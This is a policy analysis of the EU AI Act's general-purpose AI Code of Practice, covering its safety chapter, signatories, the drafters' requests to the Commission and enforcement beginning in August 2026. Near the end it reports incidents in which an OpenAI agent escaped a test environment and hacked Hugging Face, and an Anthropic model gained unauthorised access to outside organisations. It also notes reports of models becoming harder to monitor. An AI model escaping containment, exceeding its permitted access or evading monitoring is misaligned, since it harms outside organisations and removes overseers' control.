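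The drafters were judging their own work, but the alternatives in July 2025 were weak. Papadatos compared the chapter with companies' own safety policies and found that none covered all four compulsory risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Papadatos also thought the requirement to estimate actual risks, and not just capabilities, was a major advance. This praise is informed but not entirely detached, since Papadatos had given feedback on the drafts. Papadatos also overstated the legal benefit, writing that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity". The Code's stated objectives include the warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the more limited claim that the chapter was the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers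 to test and secure frontier models.

Industry's reaction was mixed. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed a simpler text that stayed closer to the law and, on security, focused on results instead of prescribing methods. It objected mainly to "open-ended risk identification", the duty to keep looking for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. Bitkom argued that this would create legal uncertainty, especially for fundamental rights and society, where few established methods exist for finding or assessing risks.

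Bitkom has a point about methods, since there is no standard test for whether a model contributes to the concentration of power. But a provider can leave out risks that do not meet the Act's definition, so the main uncertainty is whether the AI Office would accept its reasons.

Others disagreed about whether the text went too far or not far enough. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quoted Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, who thought the text was too prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the Act. A group of lawmakers around Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought it narrowed the Act. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. Both views of the text can be partly right, because the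 drafters asked for a great deal of work on four risks and left providers much more discretion over the rest.

That discretion also worries supporters of the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that want the Code fully enforced. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

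Papadatos identified another gap in the Code, which does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. The chapter does cover the development of models that later go on sale, but a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This raised a related question, because it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

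### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

An earlier European Commission list of signatories had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of them no longer appear and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined, but no major developer has left. The chapter has no practical effect on signatories without a model that poses systemic risk.

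Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list of signatories, which also omits the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Commission publishes only signatures, so the list does not show whether a missing company rejected the Code or simply never signed it.

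## What the drafters asked of the Commission, and what followed, July 2025 to 2026

When the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, the drafters of the Safety and Security chapter warned that the text was only one part of what the EU needed. In a joint statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the Commission to update the chapter regularly, limit the systemic-risk duties to a few companies, open a channel for whistleblowers, hire many more people, set up a team to follow the technology, and do more internationally. Privitera signed the statement, but it is not known which of the six requests he proposed. By December 2026, the Commission had opened a whistleblower channel and partly met some of the other requests, but it had apparently not changed the compute threshold.

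### Keeping the chapter up to date

The drafters wanted the Commission to announce, together with the Code, how it would revise the chapter. They suggested a review about every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. Independent experts and other interested parties would take part, but the review could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

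The Commission has not revised the chapter so far, but it may still act on the request, since two years from publication would be July 2027. An internal Commission note from February 2026, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), gave codes of practice low priority for the year. The note was about secondary legislation, so the low priority probably applied to the legal act that would give a code general validity, not to a revision of the text.

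There has been more progress on guidance. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how companies could forecast when their models will reach riskier levels of capability, as the digital policy project CADE reported in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July 2026 it discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Commission's October 2026 report on who should be responsible for managing risk concentrates on the four roles that providers must assign, because that part of Commitment 8 needed the most clarification.

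Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. The Commission can therefore use such guidance to change what some passages require in practice without reopening the text. This is faster than a formal review, but providers get less warning and civil society may have no chance to comment.

### Which companies the duties should cover

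The drafters wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They said they had told the AI Office this repeatedly, both publicly and directly.

The drafters' argument starts from the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model can be among the most advanced when it is released and fall well behind two years later. The compute threshold is a fixed number, so as companies train larger models, more of them pass it, including many far behind the frontier. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years.

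A common rule of thumb shows how this happens. The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the 6. The three models below are invented.

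| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Medium | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Large | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 6 × 10^26 | Yes |

The Act presumes that the medium model poses systemic risk, whether or not it is near the frontier. If the large model is typical of the frontier, the medium one used a fiftieth of the computation of a frontier model. Its provider still has the same duties as the large model's provider, unless it can persuade the Commission that the medium model does not pose systemic risk.

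The drafters mentioned "hundreds" of models but 5 to 15 *providers*. One company can release many models, so hundreds of models above the threshold need not mean hundreds of regulated companies. The mismatch they described is real, but comparing these two figures directly exaggerates it.

They proposed four remedies:

- **Raise the threshold.** At 10^26, the medium model would drop out and the large one would stay in. This is simple, but the Commission would have to repeat it as training runs grow.
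- **Make the presumption easier to contest.** A fast and reliable procedure would help the provider of the medium model, though the AI Office would need staff to examine each case.
- **Look beyond computation.** Thresholds based partly on capabilities would be closer to the Act's definition, but someone would have to choose the tests.
- **Publish enforcement priorities.** The Commission would state that it interprets the duties as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

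The last of these goes further than the others because it would narrow the risks that a provider must deal with, as well as the list of providers. It therefore bears directly on the earlier dispute over fundamental rights.

### The case against a narrower scope

One objection is that a model can be dangerous because of how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's research centre, gives the example of bias, since even a small bias can matter in a model that millions of people consult. The Act offers some support for this objection, because Recital 111 allows thresholds to take account of the number of users, and the Commission can already designate an individual model because of its impact.

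This would move the rules in the opposite direction from the one the drafters wanted. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study acknowledges that counting reach could bring in more providers and that regulators would need new expertise in harms such as bias and misinformation. Counting reach also fits poorly with Article 3(65), which always requires a link to high-impact capabilities. Reach is therefore a better reason for designating particular models than for keeping the threshold low for everyone.

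A more serious problem is that a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If a model in 2024 could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, a model with the same ability in 2026 can too, even if it is mediocre by then. The drafters could reply that the later model adds less risk because similar models are widely available and defenders have had time to adapt. This is plausible for some cyberattacks, but less so for biological weapons, where defences may take many years to build.

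Computation is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) pointed to more efficient training, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model in the table might outperform the medium one if its developer used these methods well. Raising the threshold would not fix this, and could release more capable models from the duties. Capability thresholds could address both problems, but they might increase the number of regulated providers if the Commission set them at a fixed level of danger.

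The drafters have the better reading of the Act's definition, which is explicitly relative. But the figure of 5 to 15 was their own working assumption, and the Act does not limit the number of providers.

### What became of the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a legal act made under powers the law already gives it. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that benchmarks for model capability should supplement the threshold.

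Governments had been asking for a change to the systemic-risk threshold before the drafters published their statement. In January 2025, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France wanted an update by August of that year. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief the member states in September. Bengio, one of the drafters, also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The drafters wanted much the same change as the two governments, but for different reasons.

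The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, did not resolve the matter. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, then repeat the presumption at 10^25. They also give providers some help in contesting that presumption. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained that a provider whose model passes the threshold may still argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Act already allowed such a challenge, so the guidelines only clarified the procedure that the drafters wanted.

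In its internal note of February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. No later report of a change has been found.

The Commission also does not seem to have adopted the narrow interpretation, under which only frontier-specific risks count. When enforcement began in August 2026, its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights next to the chapter's four compulsory risks, although the announcement is not a legal interpretation.

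### A channel for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a dangerous model before any regulator does. The drafters thought existing legal protections for these employees were too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel and publicize it. They wanted people who used the channel to be able to communicate anonymously and to have the same rights as those who report to a national authority, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public in some cases, and clarity about disclosing trade secrets.

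The AI Office now has such a channel, a Whistleblower Tool that lets people who work with providers report possible violations securely. The European Commission promises to treat the information confidentially, but its August 2026 announcement does not mention response deadlines or the right to go public. The tool cannot by itself protect an employee from losing their job, which matters more because the final chapter dropped the separate commitment against retaliation.

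### Staff and foresight

The drafters endorsed a target, proposed by a group of AI experts, of 100 people in the AI Office's AI Safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like the UK AI Security Institute, which hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Institute had its own headhunters, some of whom travelled to California, and it offered technical staff pay that was unusually high for government and a much faster hiring process. The drafters feared that the best candidates would go to London unless the Commission used similar methods.

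According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The total overstates how close the AI Office was to the 200 staff the drafters wanted, because the office also does other work, such as promoting innovation. The safety team had 38 percent of the staff the drafters wanted for it. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, still fewer than the drafters wanted.

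According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain also called for more staff, recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The shortage makes the dispute over scope more pressing. An even split of 38 people would give each provider between two and three if there were 15 providers, but fewer than one if there were 40. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office could do that without changing the threshold, although the other providers would still have the legal duties.

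The drafters separately asked for a foresight unit. They praised the AI Office's staff but thought urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They wanted a small group with a strong record of technical work on advanced models to do this.

The AI Office now does some of this work. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. These arrangements fall short of the permanent unit the drafters described. Outside experts can advise on a question once someone asks it, but the drafters worried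 that nobody inside the Office had time to notice the question.

### KIRA's case for a German institute

On 17 March 2025, four months before the joint statement, KIRA had argued under its own name that the AI Office could not do everything. The article, by Fox and Leicht, called for a German AI security institute that would spot new trends in AI and their political consequences early, advise the federal government on AI and national security, and research threats that AI makes possible.

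They gave two reasons why Germany should not rely on the AI Office alone. As an EU body, it has no mandate for national security. It is also a regulator, and they thought companies would more easily trust an institute that only gives advice. For the same reason, they wanted to keep the institute separate from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency due to supervise the market under the AI Act. They argued that Germany also needed its own experts because Britain and the United States might not share sensitive findings in time, and would hesitate to share them with a government that had no one to assess them.

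The proposal complements the joint statement. The AI Office would enforce EU law, while the German institute would advise one government on matters outside the Office's remit. Fox and Leicht said they did not want the institute to create new regulation. Its early-warning task resembles the foresight unit, and both texts take the British institute as their model. Fox and Leicht suggested setting up the German institute as a company owned by the federal government, which could hire quickly and pay competitive salaries. As a guide to the budget, they gave Britain's planned spending of about 60 million euros a year.

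The two plans conflict somewhat, because both would require hiring from the same small group of specialists. An institute in Berlin that pays well could make it harder for the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

The argument about trust is reasonable but has limits. Fox and Leicht could point out that the British and American institutes already tested leading models before release. But after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents that it found insufficient, according to Euronews reporting recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office then sent formal requests for information. An adviser that depends on goodwill would have had to accept what the companies gave it.

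### International engagement

The drafters expected providers' reports to give the AI Office information that no other government had. They wanted the Office to use this information in international forums and work closely with other countries, while protecting trade secrets and being careful about security.

The EU has become more active in diplomacy. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it supports a Finnish and Norwegian proposal, signed by 20 more countries, to create an international monitor for AI safety. Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, is also pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, despite resistance from the Trump administration. In November, Uuk summarised a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped the US midterm elections had improved its chances of reaching one. The more specific part of the request was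 for the AI Office to share what it learns from providers with other governments, and it is harder to tell from outside whether it does.

### Enforcement begins

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It lists these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding with providers, and to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

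The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change this timetable. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. High-risk systems are applications in sensitive areas, and their rules are separate from those for general-purpose models. While the package was being negotiated, Lawfare noted that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers.

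On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Constantin, Virkkunen later said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The Safety and Security chapter covers all three subjects. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

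That question had become urgent in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

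The Commission may find it difficult to act on that warning. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the chapter, whose recitals also call for managing risk during development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had criticised the final Code, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted, according to Uuk.

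In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.
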